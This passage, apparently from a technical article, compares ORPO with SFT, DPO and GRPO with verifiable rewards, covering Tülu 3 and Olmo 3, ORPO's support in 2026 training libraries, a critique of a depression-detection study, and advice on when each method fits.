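| DBRX Instruct | 8.26 | 52.13 | 48.50 | 41.16 |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 8.30 | 55.08 | 45.31 | 47.68 |

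Zephyr-ORPO leads by about 10 points on IFEval and BBH, comes last by a small margin on MT-Bench, and sits between the other two on AGIEval. It is unclear how much of this is due to ORPO, because the three models started from different base models and Mixtral-8x7B is much smaller. The table has no version of Mixtral-8x22B trained with SFT or DPO on the same conversations. The run shows that ORPO works at this scale and can turn a large pretrained model into a usable assistant in an afternoon. According to its model card, the model had no safety training and can produce problematic outputs.

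A single training run is also only part of the compute needed to produce a good model. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days to tune and compare their methods, roughly 375 times as many GPU-hours as the Zephyr run. A method that needs little compute per run but is sensitive to its settings can use more in total than one that works the first time.

### Tülu 3 and rewards that a program can check

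Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024 with its data and code, uses a longer recipe of SFT, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 (2025), its successor among the institute's open recipes, keeps the same order.

A verifiable reward comes from a program instead of a trained network. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer in the response with the known solution and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs the tests. Tülu 3 also used instructions with constraints that software can check, such as a minimum number of words. The program needs no preference labels and almost no GPU memory, whereas a 7B reward model takes 14 GB. Tülu 3 trained against these rewards with PPO, and Olmo 3 used a variant of GRPO.

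Such a reward is only useful if the policy writes new responses. Checking a fixed response gives the same result however much the policy has changed, so repeating the check adds no information. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten, 16 independent attempts have an 81% chance of including at least one success. GRPO then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. Once the policy succeeds half the time, new attempts contain different mistakes, and training can work on those.

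ORPO doesn't sample new attempts from the policy. A team could add this step by sampling 16 attempts, checking them and pairing a correct one with a wrong one. But it would then need compute for generation, as GRPO does, and a single pair would leave the other 14 attempts unused.

Tülu 3 still needs preference pairs because no program can check whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. DPO trains the model on those qualities, and the last stage improves skills that have right answers. ORPO could in principle replace SFT and DPO in this sequence, but Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 don't use it.

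Hugging Face describes the same change across the field. Reward models seemed essential when PPO was in common use. DPO and ORPO then made them optional, and GRPO brought rewards back, often computed by programs. In 2024, the argument for ORPO was that a team could skip reinforcement learning and lose little. That argument is weaker for a team that wants strong maths, coding or tool use, because it will probably need to generate and score responses anyway. Dropping one frozen network from an earlier stage would then save only a small part of the total training resources.

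### ORPO in the training libraries of 2026

TRL 1.0, released on March 31, 2026, implements more than 75 training methods but guarantees stability for only a few. The stable part covers SFT, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others. ORPO is in the experimental part, where an update may break existing programs without warning. An older version of Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer* loaded ORPO from the main package. ORPO was still experimental in version 1.12, according to Hugging Face's *Community Tutorials*. When Hugging Face named the next candidates for promotion, it listed KTO and several methods for training a model on another model's output, but not ORPO.

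Hugging Face decides whether to promote a method from experimental status by comparing how much people use it with how much work it takes to maintain, so the label isn't a judgment of quality. PPO is experimental too. In March 2026, Hugging Face also published a broader comparison covering nine libraries.

| Library | Direct alignment methods | Reinforcement learning | Infrastructure burden |
|---|---|---|---|
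| TRL | DPO, KTO, ORPO and others | PPO, GRPO and others | low |
| LLaMA-Factory | DPO, KTO, ORPO | PPO | low |
| torchtune | DPO | PPO | low |
| OAT | DPO, SimPO and others | PPO, GRPO and others | medium |
| OpenRLHF | DPO | PPO, GRPO and others | high |
| PRIME-RL | none | similar to GRPO | high |
| PipelineRL | none | GRPO | high |
| veRL | none | PPO, GRPO and others | very high |
| Tinker | building blocks only | building blocks only | low |

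Only two of the nine libraries support ORPO, and one of them, LLaMA-Factory, gets it from TRL. Five support DPO, and eight support some form of reinforcement learning. Hugging Face assigned the burden ratings and competes in this field, but the pattern makes sense. Several of the libraries for large-scale reinforcement learning need separate software to generate text and coordinate many machines, while ORPO runs from a single script. GRPO in TRL does too, at least for small models.

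TRL users can also get part of ORPO's benefit from the DPO trainer, which is in the stable part of the library. The trainer can add several losses together, including SFT, with weights the user chooses. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals.

Users of the ORPO trainer should not rely on its defaults. Hugging Face's current *ORPO Trainer* sets the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the rate used for Zephyr-ORPO and a tenth of the best rate for one-stage ORPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests. Its example also applies the complete loss to a model that has already been through instruction training, the combination that did worst among the ORPO variants in those tests. The example takes about half an hour on eight GPUs for a 500-million-parameter model.

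Samples of the model's answers to new prompts are a better guide to its quality than the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. The manual's claim that a growing gap indicates a better model is too optimistic, because such training statistics did little to help Rafailov and colleagues predict win rates with DPO.

### Community models and specialised tasks

ORPO is still used mainly in smaller projects. For the community model *CalmeRys 78B Orpo v0.1*, dfurman fine-tuned an existing 78-billion-parameter model on only 1,500 examples and reported that it ranked first on the Open LLM Leaderboard in October 2024. Without the starting model's score, we can't tell how much the fine-tuning helped, and with so few examples it may not have helped much.

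Arcan (2026), in *From Baselines to Preferences*, compared ORPO, DPO and KTO on a specialised classification task, detecting signs of anxiety and depression in text. The data came from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews of 7 to 33 minutes, conducted by a virtual interviewer that a person controlled remotely. Each model chose among four combined labels. Arcan trained every preference method with both LoRA and QLoRA, before and after rebalancing the classes, and compared them with SFT and with older, much smaller classifiers.

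Results differed more among the preference methods than within the other groups of methods. Rebalancing was decisive for some preference methods but not others, and the small classifiers remained competitive. Class balance could affect ORPO because its SFT term trains the policy to reproduce labels in the proportions found in the training data, and about 68% of the cases counted as showing some anxiety.

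However, Arcan derived the labels during preprocessing, so they are not clinical diagnoses. The published table also lists 97 anxiety cases and 89 depression cases for both the training and test sets, and the percentages imply 142 texts in each set. If each text is one interview, a collection of 189 is too small for two separate sets of 142. Either at least 95 interviews appear in both sets, which would inflate the test scores, or the table contains an error.

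Arcan recommends starting with simple baselines and adding preference training only where it demonstrably helps. This is sound advice for a classifier whatever the method, because preference pairs add little information beyond the correct labels.

### When each method is the sensible choice

One-stage ORPO suits a team with a pretrained model, a few thousand good preference pairs and little time, as in the Zephyr run. The chosen responses must be worth imitating. The team should also run plain SFT on the chosen responses to check whether the rejected ones add anything. SFT takes half the compute per pass, and it matched ORPO in several of the experiments with synthetic data or narrow tasks.

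For general chat, a short SFT stage followed by DPO is the safer default. DPO scores about as well as two-stage ORPO, more libraries support it, and precomputed reference probabilities or adapters avoid most of the extra memory it needs. ORPO's preference term is a reasonable alternative after SFT when the data arrive as a stream, or when updating every weight of a very large model leaves no memory for a reference model.

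GRPO with verifiable rewards makes sense when a program can check whether an answer is good and the model already produces some good answers. If every attempt fails, SFT on worked solutions should come first. The team also needs hardware to generate text throughout training and someone to monitor it for problems. Hugging Face plans to add automatic warnings for some common failures, such as rewards that hardly differ within a group.

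A learned reward model is worth its cost when quality matters but no program can check it, and the team has many more prompts than labels. Large chat services are in this position. They can collect new comparisons as the policy changes and spread the cost of one reward model over several training runs. A small team with a fixed set of pairs has less to gain from a reward model. The comparison by Ivison and colleagues suggests that such a team should spend its money on better data before paying for one.

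For a model that strangers will use, safety should matter more than any of these savings. Given ORPO's results on unfamiliar harmful requests in the study by Janiak and colleagues, a team that chooses ORPO to save GPU-hours should use some of the saved hours to test the model's safety on kinds of requests missing from its training data.
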